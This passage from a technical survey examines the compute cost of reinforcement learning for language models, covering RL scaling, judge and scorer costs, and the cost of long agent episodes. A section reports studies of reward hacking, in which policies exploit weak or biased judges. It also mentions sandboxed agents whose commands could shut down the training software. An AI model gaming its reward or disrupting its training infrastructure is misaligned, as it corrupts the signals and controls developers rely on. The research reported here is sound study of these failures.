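Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile for OpenAI while it used a small part of total training compute. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, scaling it up tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord also estimates that matching a jump between GPT generations would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute, but this combines his rule with a separate rough estimate of how inference trades off against pretraining.

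Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the data are too thin to support the 10,000-fold figure. The charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and the slope depends on the algorithm. In one study, an algorithm called Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks, though the study used far less compute than o1 or o3 did. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was cheap, and has probably made it more efficient since.

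The paper version of the essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, partly answers the first objection. It reproduces another version of the o1 chart with relative compute on the axis, which confirms that both panels cover a factor of 100. It adds no data points, and the absolute amounts of compute remain secret.

Ord's arithmetic holds up reasonably well. Fitting a straight line to the scores gives a factor of about 4,300 for going from 20% to 80% with o1 and 7,400 with o3. Benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, and fitting one gives 11,000 for o1 and 4,500 for o3. All four estimates are within about a factor of 2.5 of 10,000.

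The result is much more sensitive to the slope, which in these charts is about 16 points for each tenfold increase in training. At 12 points the factor would be 100,000, and at 20 points it would be 1,000. If a newer algorithm doubled the slope at large scale, 100 times more training would help about as much as 100 times more inference. Nobody has published such a result at the scale of o3.

Ord's comparison between o3 and GPT-5 adds little, because OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, and Ord infers a tenfold increase partly from the pattern he is testing. The 10,000-fold figure fairly describes two OpenAI models on one maths competition, but it is weak evidence about what another developer would get today.

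The shape of the curve is more useful for budgeting, because scores rise by a fixed amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Microsoft AI reports the same log-linear pattern. Halving the cost of training therefore gives a one-time gain on the same budget, about 5 points at the slope in OpenAI's charts.

### Judging a speedup by cost to target quality

A method that shortens each step may need more of them, so Gholipour and colleagues propose comparing methods by cost to target quality, the GPU-hours a run uses until the policy first reaches a chosen score. The invented figures below compare four runs that aim for 60% on the same test:

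| Run | GPU-hours per step | Steps to reach 60% | GPU-hours to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.0 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Faster decoding | 2.9 | 1,000 | 2,900 |
| Staler rollouts | 2.0 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Better choice of problems | 4.4 | 600 | 2,640 |

The cheapest run has the slowest steps, and the run with the fastest steps ranks third on cost. The ranking can also change with the target score, since some methods learn quickly at first and fall behind later, so it is best to compare costs at several scores. Scores on small tests are noisy, and a run can reach the target early by luck, so a developer should average a few evaluations or repeat the run.

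Most papers don't report enough to calculate this cost. A breakdown by type of method shows where the evidence is missing, and why only 12 of the survey's 80 methods have measured gains in both speed and learning:

| Type of method | Methods | Report a gain in speed | Report a gain in learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping generation and training | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| Better use of hardware, including low precision | 15 | 15 | 0 |
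| Scheduling by length | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Stopping or pausing attempts | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Speculative decoding | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Choosing finished rollouts | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Filtering and allocating problems | 17 | 5 | 17 |

This reporting gap is harmless for speculative decoding with exact sampling. It is much more serious for methods that overlap generation and training, because stale rollouts can increase the number of training steps. Papers on filtering usually omit the time saved.

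DeepScaleR comes closest to reporting its full compute use. It raised the length limit on attempts in stages, from 8,000 to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens, and used about 3,800 A100 GPU-hours. Its developers estimated that training at the full length from the start would have taken 70,000 GPU-hours, so the 18-fold saving is only as reliable as that estimate.

Readers can catch many misleading speedup claims by checking what the method was compared with and whether the headline figure is the best case. StreamRL was 1.12 to 2.12 times faster than veRL, but only 1.06 to 1.41 times faster than a baseline that StreamRL's developers built. StaleFlow's gains reached 2.68 times by one measure, but its averages reached only 2.01 times.

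Any method that drops work needs to be compared with dropping the same amount at random. ESPO stops attempts that seem likely to fail, which cut the number of tokens by more than 20%. It scored 46.28% on AIME 2024, while stopping attempts at random at the same rate scored 42.4%. The difference comes from how well ESPO chooses which attempts to stop. In 2.7% of cases, it stopped an attempt that would have succeeded.

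### Which savings add up

Combining two methods helps most when they remove different kinds of waste. Gholipour and colleagues go through all 21 pairs of method types, but researchers have measured the extra gain for only two of them. Three more pairs exist together in a working system without a separate measurement, and the other 16 entries are predictions from how the methods work. The pairs most relevant here are:

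| Combination | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and asynchronous training | Gains add up | One avoids useless rollouts, the other avoids idle GPUs |
| Choosing finished rollouts and speculative decoding | Gains add up | One shortens updates, the other generation |
| Filtering and choosing finished rollouts | Gains overlap | Both target groups with little signal |
| Filtering and drafts from earlier rollouts | They interfere | Skipped problems leave fewer recent answers to copy |
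| Asynchronous training and speculative decoding | They interfere | The drafts match a changing policy less well |
| Asynchronous training and old rollouts | Works with a stricter age limit | Both add staleness |
| Scheduling by length, early stopping and speculative decoding | Gains overlap | All three shorten the wait for long attempts |

TailSieve reports a 1.67-fold speedup from sending the slow attempts to separate GPUs. Adding speculative decoding for those attempts raised the speedup to 2.59, so speculative decoding contributed a further factor of 1.55.

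For other pairs, the survey recommends four runs: the baseline, each method alone, and both together. If the combined speedup is close to the product of the separate ones, the methods are complementary. This test can mislead when it compares the times of whole steps. Suppose generation takes 65% of a step, a filter halves the number of rollouts, and faster decoding makes each one 1.8 times quicker. The separate speedups for the step are 1.48 and 1.41, which multiply to 2.08. The combined speedup is only 1.88, although neither method interferes with the other, because the update still takes as long as before. Comparing generation times avoids this problem, since the separate speedups of 2 and 1.8 multiply to 3.6, which matches the combined speedup.

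## Paying for the scoring of rollouts

Every method for getting more learning from a rollout relies on the rollout's reward. Computing that reward can take a fraction of a second on a CPU or more GPU time than generating the rollout did. When a model does the scoring, the compute required depends mainly on how many tokens the model reads and writes.

### Kinds of scorer

The cheapest scorer is a rule, such as DeepSeek's answer-matching program. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, recommends tasks that a program can check wherever possible, because the check is nearly free and always gives the same answer the same score. But *VerifyBench* (2025) points out that a rule can reject a correct answer because of its form or formatting.

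Scoring code requires a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code is tested. The tests take CPU time and no GPU time, but the policy update may have to wait for the slowest test.

Other tasks need a model to score the rollouts. A scalar reward model reads the question and the rollout once and outputs a number, so it does almost no decoding. A judge writes out its reasoning before giving a score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that judges can be about five times slower than scalar reward models in fairly controlled comparisons.

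A judge can also use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one question. It decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of those it meets. Some projects put all the criteria in one call, while others use a call for each. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) samples several verdicts on every criterion, so 10 criteria with 4 verdicts each would need 40 outputs for a single rollout. For agents, some judges score every turn of the episode.

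### A cost formula for judges

The GPU time a judge takes for one rollout is roughly

$$C = m\left(W + \frac{R}{k}\right)$$

W is the number of tokens the judge writes, and R is the number it reads that aren't already in its KV cache. k is how many tokens a GPU can read in the time it takes to write one, and m is the number of active weights in the judge divided by the number in the policy. C is in units of one token written by the policy. For a judge behind a paid service, k is the price of an output token divided by the price of an input token.

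On the hardware in the *TAILROLL* tests, writing a token cost about 10 times as much as reading one (k ≈ 10). Suppose a judge of the same size as the policy writes 2,000 tokens about a 4,000-token answer. Reading the answer costs 400 units and writing costs 2,000, so writing makes up 83% of the judge's cost. Generating the answer cost 4,000 units, so scoring adds 60% to that.

If the same judge writes 2,000 tokens about a 100,000-token agent transcript, reading costs 10,000 units and writing still costs 2,000, so reading makes up 83% of the total. Reading and writing cost the same when R = kW, which here means reading 20,000 tokens.

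Cutting the judge's reasoning from 2,000 tokens to 200 lowers the cost of scoring the short answer by a factor of four, but the cost of scoring the transcript by only 15%. For long transcripts, giving the judge less to read, or not making it read the same text twice, saves much more. The table assumes a rubric of 12 criteria and an episode of 50 equal turns, with 200 tokens written per criterion or turn.

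| Scorer | 4,000-token answer | 100,000-token transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | About 0 | About 0 |
| Reward model, one reading | 400 | 10,000 |
| Judge writing 2,000 tokens | 2,400 | 12,000 |
| One call per criterion, KV cache reused | 2,800 | 12,400 |
| One call per criterion, no reuse | 7,200 | 122,400 |
| One call per turn, KV cache reused | | 20,000 |
| One call per turn, no reuse | | 265,000 |

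If the policy wrote 20,000 tokens of that transcript and tools returned the rest, generating the episode cost about 28,000 units, and a judge that rereads the history at every turn would cost more than nine times as much. A judge's largest single request also determines the longest trajectory it can score, according to *SeekJudge* (2026), which covers judges for agents that operate a computer.

### What scoring has cost in training runs

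Scoring takes a small part of each training step when it uses rules or small judges. For RollPacker, Gao and colleagues timed the training of a 14-billion-parameter model. Scoring took 5% of the step time for maths, 7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, and 13% for code.

Scoring's share of step time for code rose to nearly 22% once RollPacker had shortened the rollouts. The tests probably took about as long as before, since 13 seconds of a 100-second step would be 19% of a step 1.48 times shorter. Scoring was still not the longest phase, but it had become worth speeding up. About 5% of problems hit the 30-second test limit, and the whole batch waited for them.

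Scoring can also take up most of a run. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes training without reference answers, in which Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, verifies the most common answer among the attempts at each question. Early in training, a step took about 100 seconds without scoring, 180 with a language model as judge and 300 with Lean. The Lean time is for 128 questions, with only one verification each.

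In *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a small model learns to suggest ideas that help a larger, fixed model solve problems. Scoring its 8 suggestions for one problem takes 1,024 attempts by the large model and 1,024 judge calls, so nearly all the training compute goes to computing the reward.

The increase in training time can understate how much compute a judge uses. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a judge that assesses every search an agent makes. The judge has 117 billion weights, 5.1 billion of them active, and fits on one GPU. Training with it took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four for ordinary GRPO. That is 33% more time but 66% more GPU-hours (58.5 compared with 35.2). The GPU reserved for the judge accounts for half of the extra GPU-hours, and the longer running time of the other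 four accounts for the rest.

### Idle reward processors

Judge models run in bursts, so a GPU reserved for one is often idle. In *RollArt*, Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on software engineering tasks and reserved 4 of their 32 H800s for a 7-billion-weight judge. Those four averaged 7.4% utilization, which probably measures the share of time in use rather than the share of peak arithmetic. They were 12.5% of the GPUs, but scoring kept the equivalent of only about 0.9% of the total busy. In the RollPacker tests, a judge's GPU averaged 22.6% utilization.

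One remedy is a serverless platform, which starts processors on demand. Gao and colleagues tested this on 16 H800 GPUs running three maths jobs. Eight GPUs trained the models throughout. In the first setup, the other eight were split evenly between rollouts and judges. In the second, all eight generated rollouts, and the judges ran on the serverless platform. Average rollout time fell from 158 to 77 seconds, and GPU utilization rose from 6% to 88%.

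Nearly all of that speedup comes from having twice as many GPUs for rollouts. The comparison leaves out the cost of the remote judges. That cost should be small if the platform charges only for time in use, since 6% of four GPUs is about a quarter of one GPU. Sending the rollouts over the network took 0.01 seconds per call on average.

The judge can also share GPUs with the policy. RollPacker does this with an Nvidia feature that lets two programs run on one GPU at once, which made steps up to 1.25 times faster than sharing without it. The judge's weights leave less GPU memory for the policy's KV caches, so RollPacker keeps at least half of those weights in CPU memory while the judge scores the longest answers, and loads them layer by layer as needed.

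### Scoring rollouts as they finish

In lockstep training, most rollouts finish long before the last one, so the software can score them while the rest are still running. This doesn't affect quality because the scores stay the same. In the RollPacker tests, it made the whole step 1.48 times faster for a 7-billion-weight model with answers of up to 8,000 tokens, and 1.18 times faster for a 32-billion-weight model with answers of up to 32,000. The gain shrinks as answers get longer because generation takes up more of the step.

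SeekJudge starts judging before an episode ends, which cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round. Most of the overhead was time when training was waiting for the judge.

For code, RollPacker also shortens the time limit on tests. It records the longest time that a correct program has taken on each test case and stops later programs at 1.5 times that, with a minimum of 2 seconds and a maximum of 30. Rollouts and scoring together became 1.6 times faster on average. However, a correct but unusually slow program can now get a reward of 0.

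### Cheaper judges

A smaller judge lowers m, which makes both reading and writing cheaper. *DecomposeRL* (2026), on training a model to check claims by asking questions about them, compares a judge with 32 billion weights to eight models with 0.4 billion weights each. With the large judge, which occupied one of two H100s, the run took 120 hours, or 240 GPU-hours. With the small judges, everything ran on one H100 in 48 hours. Training the small judges took another 24 GPU-hours, but that is needed only once. Accuracy with the small judges fell from 86.3% to 85.8% on the main tests and by about one point on two others.

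Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) made a wider comparison in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They used a range of judges to train small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with rubrics. The last column of the table applies their prices to 96,000 rollouts, about the size of one of their runs.

| Judge | Calls per answer | Tokens per answer | Cost per 1,000 answers | Cost of 96,000 answers |
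|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.6 | 21,321 | $133.20 | $12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.6 | 17,093 | $99.70 | $9,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.3 | 5,498 | $0.77 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 4.3 | 5,514 | $0.45 | $43 |
| GPT oss 20B | 4.3 | 6,157 | $0.08 | $8 |

The first two judges decided one criterion per call, and the others up to three. Opus used 3.9 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B but cost 296 times as much, so most of the difference in cost comes from the price per token. Running Gemma 4 26B on the developer's own hardware took 0.51 H100-seconds per answer, or about 14 GPU-hours for 96,000 answers. At $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, that is $20 to $41, close to the price of the paid service.

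Policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average 1 point below those trained with the best judge in each test, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Policies trained with the cheapest judge that met an accuracy threshold scored on average 2.7 points below the best, and on one medical test they achieved only 46% of the improvement.

Saving money on the judge sometimes harmed training. The smallest policy ended up worse than with no training at all when its judge was LFM2 24B, which often disagreed with stronger models. Qwen3-8B agreed fairly well with the stronger models but still ruined the policies it scored, so agreement isn't a reliable guide to how well a judge will work in training. Plesner and colleagues never trained a policy with Opus or GPT-5.5 as the judge, so their results don't show how much better the most expensive option would have been.

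A cheaper way to use a strong judge is to send it only the cases that a weak judge scores with low confidence. If Gemma 4 26B scores everything and Opus rechecks 10%, the cost per 1,000 answers is $0.45 + 0.10 × $133.20, or about $14. But the weak judge's confident mistakes never reach the strong one. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) examines the loss of reliability from such cascades. In reinforcement learning, the problem may grow during the run because the policy learns to write whatever the weak judge confidently accepts. Sending the strong judge a random sample as well would catch some of these mistakes.

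If a program can check part of the requirement, it can run before the judge. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends counting the judge's score only if the rollout passes the rule check. This is meant to stop the policy from getting partial credit for broken code, but it also means the judge need not run on rollouts that fail.

More judge compute doesn't always produce a better policy. *RRC* (2026), which turns rankings of answers into rewards, gave a rival method extra judge compute for a fair comparison and found that this alone wasn't enough for the rival to match RRC.

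### A weak judge is easier to exploit

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score without doing the task better. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how it depends on the judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, keeping everything else identical. They describe GPT-OSS-120B as substantially more expensive to run.

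Before training, the researchers compared each judge with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini matched the majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92% of each. Every 25 steps during training, they took the criteria that the judge had just started to credit and calculated the share, by rubric weight, that all three stronger models rejected.

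| Judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the policy had stopped improving. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, and it had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy with the stronger judge had reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. Training on the weak judge's scores after step 200 therefore made the policy worse, and the developer would have had to pay for generating those rollouts as well as for scoring them. The most common grading error was to credit an answer that met only one part of a criterion with several parts. Each configuration had a single run, though policies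 with 14 and 32 billion weights showed the same pattern with the weak judge on medical questions.

Plesner and colleagues' more favorable results may partly reflect their shorter training runs, which lasted about 100 steps. They also didn't test for reward hacking. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty scorers, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in a judge and policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. A cheap judge could therefore seem reliable in a short trial but fail in a run five times as long.

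Price is also an imperfect measure of how weak a judge is. GPT-OSS-20B is the cheapest judge in Plesner and colleagues' cost table, yet Mahmoud and colleagues found that it agreed with the stronger models on 90% or more of the criteria, far more than GPT-4o-mini did. But an 8-billion-weight policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge scored 0.37 on HealthBench, compared with 0.45 for one trained with Gemma 4 26B.

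Using a stronger judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. When the three strong models graded with the medical rubrics, they preferred the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on 86% of questions, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained model on 78%. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, so the policy learned to write longer answers that made more claims, including more false ones.

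A developer can use a cheap judge for training and a strong one only for occasional checks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this in its tests, where a stronger judge grades a held-out set every 20 steps. At Plesner and colleagues' price for Opus, grading 300 answers costs about $40, so 18 checks over 450 steps would cost about $720, around a twentieth of the cost of scoring 96,000 rollouts with Opus.

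Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. This gap narrowed as the policy learned the rubric's criteria, and stopped narrowing within 100 steps of when the strong models' scores peaked. Each check requires the policy to generate 3,000 answers, so it replaces the cost of a second judge with the cost of more generation.

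## What one long agent episode costs

A judge can score an agent's transcript in one reading, but the agent rereads the growing transcript at every turn. Gholipour and colleagues divide the cost of an episode into the tokens the model writes, the repeated prefills as the context grows, and the time spent waiting for tools. A budget for long episodes also needs to include the sandbox and the memory the KV cache occupies while a tool runs.

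### Reading the same text at every turn

Take an episode of 200 turns. In each turn the model writes 500 tokens of reasoning and commands, and a tool returns 500 tokens of output. The model writes 100,000 tokens in total. But turn 2 starts with 1,000 tokens of history, turn 3 with 2,000, and turn 200 with 199,000. If each turn adds m tokens, an episode of T turns reads

$$m\,\big(0 + 1 + \dots + (T-1)\big) = m\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

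tokens, which is 19.9 million here. An episode of 400 turns reads 79.8 million, so twice the turns means twice the writing and four times the reading. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which measured several agent applications, found the same quadratic growth.

The KV cache removes most of this work, and companies that sell access to models pass on part of the saving. They charge one price for new input, a much lower one for input already in the cache, and a higher one for output. The cost of an episode is then

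$$\text{cost} = p_{\text{out}}\,O + p_{\text{new}}\,U + p_{\text{hit}}\,H + p_{\text{box}}\,D$$

where O is the number of tokens written, U the number of new tokens read, H the number read from the cache, and D the hours for which the episode holds its sandbox. Several recent papers on coding agents use the first three terms, including *TurnCost* (2026) and *Context Has a Price* (2026).

*An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) lists prices for Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, of $3 per million new input tokens, $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to the example, counting only the tool output as new input at each turn and excluding the cost of the sandbox.

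| Turns | Tokens written | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching | Share of the cached bill spent on rereading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25,000 | 1.2 million | $4.05 | $0.81 | 45% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 5.0 million | $15.60 | $2.37 | 62% |
| 200 | 100,000 | 19.9 million | $61.20 | $7.74 | 77% |
| 400 | 200,000 | 79.8 million | $242.40 | $27.48 | 87% |

Caching cuts the cost of the 200-turn episode by 87%. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) measured a similar saving at a company using Claude Opus, where 99.3% of the input came from the cache and the bill was 88.6% lower than it would have been at the normal input price.

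Caching makes the quadratic term smaller but does not remove it, as *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) derives for a project that ran many agents over long dialogues. Going from 200 turns to 400 still multiplies the cached bill by about 3.5. According to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), as the context grew, rereading it rose from 13% to 53% of the cost in one set of recorded sessions and from 30% to 73% in another. At a context of 100,000 tokens, even a trivial text search can cost as much as 1,000 tokens of output, because the model has to reread the whole context to see the result.

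This makes the number of turns the most important quantity to estimate. In the *Empirical Cost Attribution* study, the same task with the same settings took from 7 to 18 turns. The model reads 2.6 times as much in 18 turns as in 7 if a large fixed prompt dominates the context, and 7.3 times as much if nearly all of the context comes from earlier turns. An average over a few trial episodes can therefore be a poor estimate.

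A low price for new input is a poor guide to the cost of a long episode. Cursor's Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million new input tokens, $0.20 per million cached tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Its new input and output prices are a sixth of Sonnet's, but the 200-turn episode would cost $4.26, more than half of what it would cost with Sonnet. Rereading cached tokens would account for 93% of the $4.26.

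### The cache on a developer's own GPUs

A developer who generates rollouts on rented GPUs pays for GPU time. With a working cache, the GPUs in the example prefill only the 99,500 tokens of tool output. If writing a token takes ten times as much GPU time as prefilling one, as on the hardware in the *TAILROLL* tests, prefilling them adds about 10% to the GPU time spent writing. Without a cache, the GPUs would prefill 19.9 million tokens, and the episode would take 19 times as much GPU time as it does with the cache.

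Rereading still takes GPU time in this case, because the GPU has to fetch the whole cache from memory for every token it writes. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 base model needs about 5.5 gigabytes of cache at 100,000 tokens, the average context in the example. Writing 100,000 tokens therefore requires fetching about 550 terabytes, which takes an H800 about 160 seconds at full memory speed. The 5% utilization assumed earlier allows only 140 seconds in total for writing those tokens, so it is too optimistic for episodes this long. A 400-turn episode would spend four times as long fetching its cache.

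The savings also depend on every turn reaching the GPU that holds its cache. RadixArk's software sends each new episode to the group of GPUs with the fewest active requests and keeps it there until the episode ends. If a request arrives without its episode label, the software stops with an error, because sending the request elsewhere would lose the cache with no record in the logs.

RadixArk's run read 96% of its input from the cache. When half of each turn's tokens come from tools, the highest possible rate for an episode of T turns is 1 − 1/T, or 96.7% for 30 turns, the longest episode RadixArk allowed. For 200 turns the limit is 99.5%, so 96% would be a poor result. The GPUs would prefill about 800,000 tokens at that rate, instead of 100,000 at the limit, and the extra prefill would take as much time as generating 70,000 tokens.

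Training adds to this GPU time because each weight update makes the caches of unfinished episodes out of date. Suppose the example episode lasts 50 minutes and the weights change every 263 seconds, the median step time in RadixArk's run. The roughly 11 cache rebuilds together take as much GPU time as writing 110,000 tokens, which doubles the GPU time needed to generate the episode. Gao and colleagues rebuild the caches in RollArt. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA instead let each episode continue with a cache computed with older weights. This saves the prefill but widens the gap between the probabilities recorded during generation and those the trainer computes.

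### Waiting for tools

Only 90 to 100 of the 128 episodes in RadixArk's run were generating at any given time. An average episode therefore spent about a quarter of its time waiting, while its cache took up memory that another episode could have used.

Holding a 5.5-gigabyte cache takes about 7% of an H800's memory. If each tool call takes five seconds, the 200 waits in the example use the equivalent of 70 GPU-seconds. If each call takes a minute, as a slow test suite might, the waits use 14 GPU-minutes, several times the GPU time needed to generate the tokens.

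The developer can instead drop the cache and prefill the history again when the tool finishes. For this model and chip, that uses less GPU time only if the tool runs for more than about three and a half minutes. The threshold hardly depends on the length of the context, because both waiting and prefill use more GPU time when the history is longer. It applies only if other episodes are ready to use the freed memory.

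### Starting sandboxes and losing them

A coding agent needs its own sandbox, which someone has to start, keep running for the whole episode and delete afterwards. In Gao and colleagues' software engineering run, a successful step averaged 366 seconds, of which generation took 54%, the policy update 23% and starting the sandboxes 15%. Starting a sandbox means downloading a disk image and launching a container from it. When hundreds start together, the downloads saturate the network, and some take several minutes.

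When some sandboxes failed to start, the average step took 513 seconds, and starting sandboxes accounted for 78% of rollout time. In a later production run on more than 3,000 GPUs, slow starts affected 7 of 60 training iterations. The longest iteration lasted an hour and a half, and the training GPUs spent up to 62% of an iteration idle, waiting for enough finished episodes. Gao and colleagues estimate that removing this wait would have cut training time by 22%.

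Their main fix was to keep copies of the disk images close to the machines that use them. More than 99.99% of sandboxes then started within a minute. They also tested starting extra attempts and dropping the slowest, much as RollPacker does. This made rollouts up to 1.62 times faster, but the fastest setting used extra GPU time because it started 432 attempts to fill a batch of 256. They measured the gain on maths problems with few turns, where discarding an attempt wastes little compute.

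An agent can also disrupt the machine it runs on. NVIDIA's containers for software tasks shared memory and processes with the host computer, so a runaway program in one sandbox could crash every episode on that machine. NVIDIA added a monitor that kills programs using too much memory and a filter that blocks commands an agent could use to shut down the training software. The price per token doesn't include this work, and a first experiment with agents should include time for it.

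### A floor on elapsed time

An agent can't write its tenth command until it has seen the result of the ninth, so the turns have to run in order. If the model writes o_t tokens in turn t at a speed of v tokens per second, and the tool then takes w_t seconds, the episode lasts at least

$$D \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{o_t}{v} + w_t\right)$$

At 50 tokens per second and five seconds per tool call, the example episode spends 2,000 seconds generating tokens and 1,000 seconds on tool calls, for a total of 50 minutes. More GPUs let more episodes run at once but don't shorten each one. Fuller batches lower the cost per token but make each episode longer. If a full batch halves the generation speed, the example takes 83 minutes.

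The floor matters most when a run needs many updates. In lockstep training, K updates take at least K × D. In asynchronous training, if the trainer is always busy and rollouts may be at most S updates old, the time between updates can't be shorter than D/S, and the whole run takes at least

$$\frac{K\,D}{S}$$

The table gives this minimum for 1,000 updates. A limit of eight updates is about the most that the maths experiments described earlier support.

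| Length of the longest episode | Lockstep, or at most 1 update old | At most 8 updates old |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 days | 21 hours |
| 50 minutes | 35 days | 4 days |
| 4 hours | 167 days | 21 days |
| 8 hours | 333 days | 42 days |

Buying more GPUs doesn't change these figures. A developer can instead make fewer and larger updates, accept staler data, make the model generate text faster, or cut episodes off. RadixArk ended every episode after 30 turns or one hour. Even so, an episode that used its full hour would have overlapped with about 14 updates. The average episode was far shorter. With 128 in progress and 64 finishing every 263 seconds, it can't have lasted much more than nine minutes.

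RadixArk also measures the staleness of a group of eight attempts at a task by the oldest policy version that generated any part of any attempt. One slow attempt can therefore make the whole group stale. Time limits, like age limits, remove the longest attempts from the training data.

### One score for thousands of decisions

When the only score comes at the end, the policy also learns less per token from longer episodes, partly because long episodes can fail almost every time. Suppose each turn has a 1% chance of a mistake that the agent can't recover from. An episode of 200 turns then succeeds 13% of the time, and one of 400 turns 1.8% of the time. In groups of 8 attempts, 68% of groups contain both successes and failures at 200 turns, compared with 13% at 400. Getting one of these useful groups therefore takes 1.2 million generated tokens at 200 turns and 12 million at 400, without counting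 any increase in tokens read. Real agents often recover from mistakes, so the effect should be weaker in practice.

Even a useful group gives only vague guidance, because GRPO gives every decision in an episode the same advantage, when perhaps only one in 200 settled the outcome. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a model for long agent tasks, notes that a failed episode may contain plenty of good work before a late error, and a successful one may contain wasteful or badly supported steps. Averaging out this misplaced credit and blame takes many groups, which is expensive when episodes are long.

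In Cursor's training, a rollout can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one example Cursor gives, the model tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final reward, so Cursor found the reward a poor way to discourage it.

### Summarizing the context

Replacing the history with a summary from time to time reduces the reading. If the model in the 200-turn example writes a 5,000-token summary after every 50 turns and continues from that alone, it reads 5.8 million tokens instead of 19.9 million, including the reading needed to write the summaries. At Sonnet's prices, the episode costs $3.78 instead of $7.74. The context never exceeds about 55,000 tokens, so the cache takes much less memory during tool calls. Because each summary shortens the history again, reading grows in proportion to the number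 of turns.

Cursor trained Composer 1.5 during reinforcement learning to summarize its work when it ran out of context. The software prompted the model for a summary and then let it continue, sometimes several times on a hard task. Cursor says the model kept its original accuracy as the context length varied, but its announcement gives no figures for accuracy or for the compute saved.

Smaller edits can backfire. Deleting some old tool output saves a little at every later turn, but the cache is valid only up to the first change, so the provider charges the full price once for everything after it. If s tokens follow the d deleted ones, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the deletion pays for itself after

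$$n = \frac{9s}{d}$$

more turns. Removing 10,000 tokens that have 50,000 after them takes 45 turns to pay off. *Context Has a Price* warns that methods which reduce the number of tokens can therefore raise the cost. A limit on the size of the context doesn't limit the total either, as *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) points out, since the total also depends on the number of calls. If the agent needs extra turns to find something that the summary left out, those turns can use up the saving.

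### Training on selected turns

Another approach is to avoid running whole episodes. *PivotRL* (2026), by researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, starts from finished episodes that an expert model produced. It cuts each one into turns and has the policy write several versions of the next action at each turn. A verifier checks whether each version is acceptable, for example by comparing it with the expert's action using a rule or by asking a small judge model. PivotRL then trains with GRPO on the turns where some versions pass and others fail, leaving out any that the policy already handles well.

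The filter matters because 71% of randomly chosen turns on two benchmarks gave no learning signal. The verifier also matters, because a policy rewarded only for exact copies of the expert's action scored 57.3 on a tool-use benchmark, slightly below the 58.4 from plain supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

The full method did better on three of four benchmarks, starting from a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights:

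| Benchmark | Task | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Conversations with tools | 44.4 | 58.4 | 63.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software bugs | 19.1 | 37.4 | 32.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command line | 5.4 | 13.8 | 20.0 |
| BrowseComp | Web search | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores on unrelated tests such as maths by 9.5 points on average, while PivotRL left them almost unchanged. PivotRL reached competitive accuracy on SWE-Bench with a quarter as many rollout turns as reinforcement learning on full episodes.

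Using a quarter of the turns does not necessarily use a quarter of the GPU-hours. In an ordinary episode, the update processes 200,000 tokens and learns from the 100,000 that the model wrote. When the trainer trains on a single turn after 100,000 tokens of history, it processes 100,500 tokens to learn from 500, unless it can share the history between attempts. The savings should be greatest where tools are slow and histories are short. PivotRL also needs expert episodes, which someone has to generate once.

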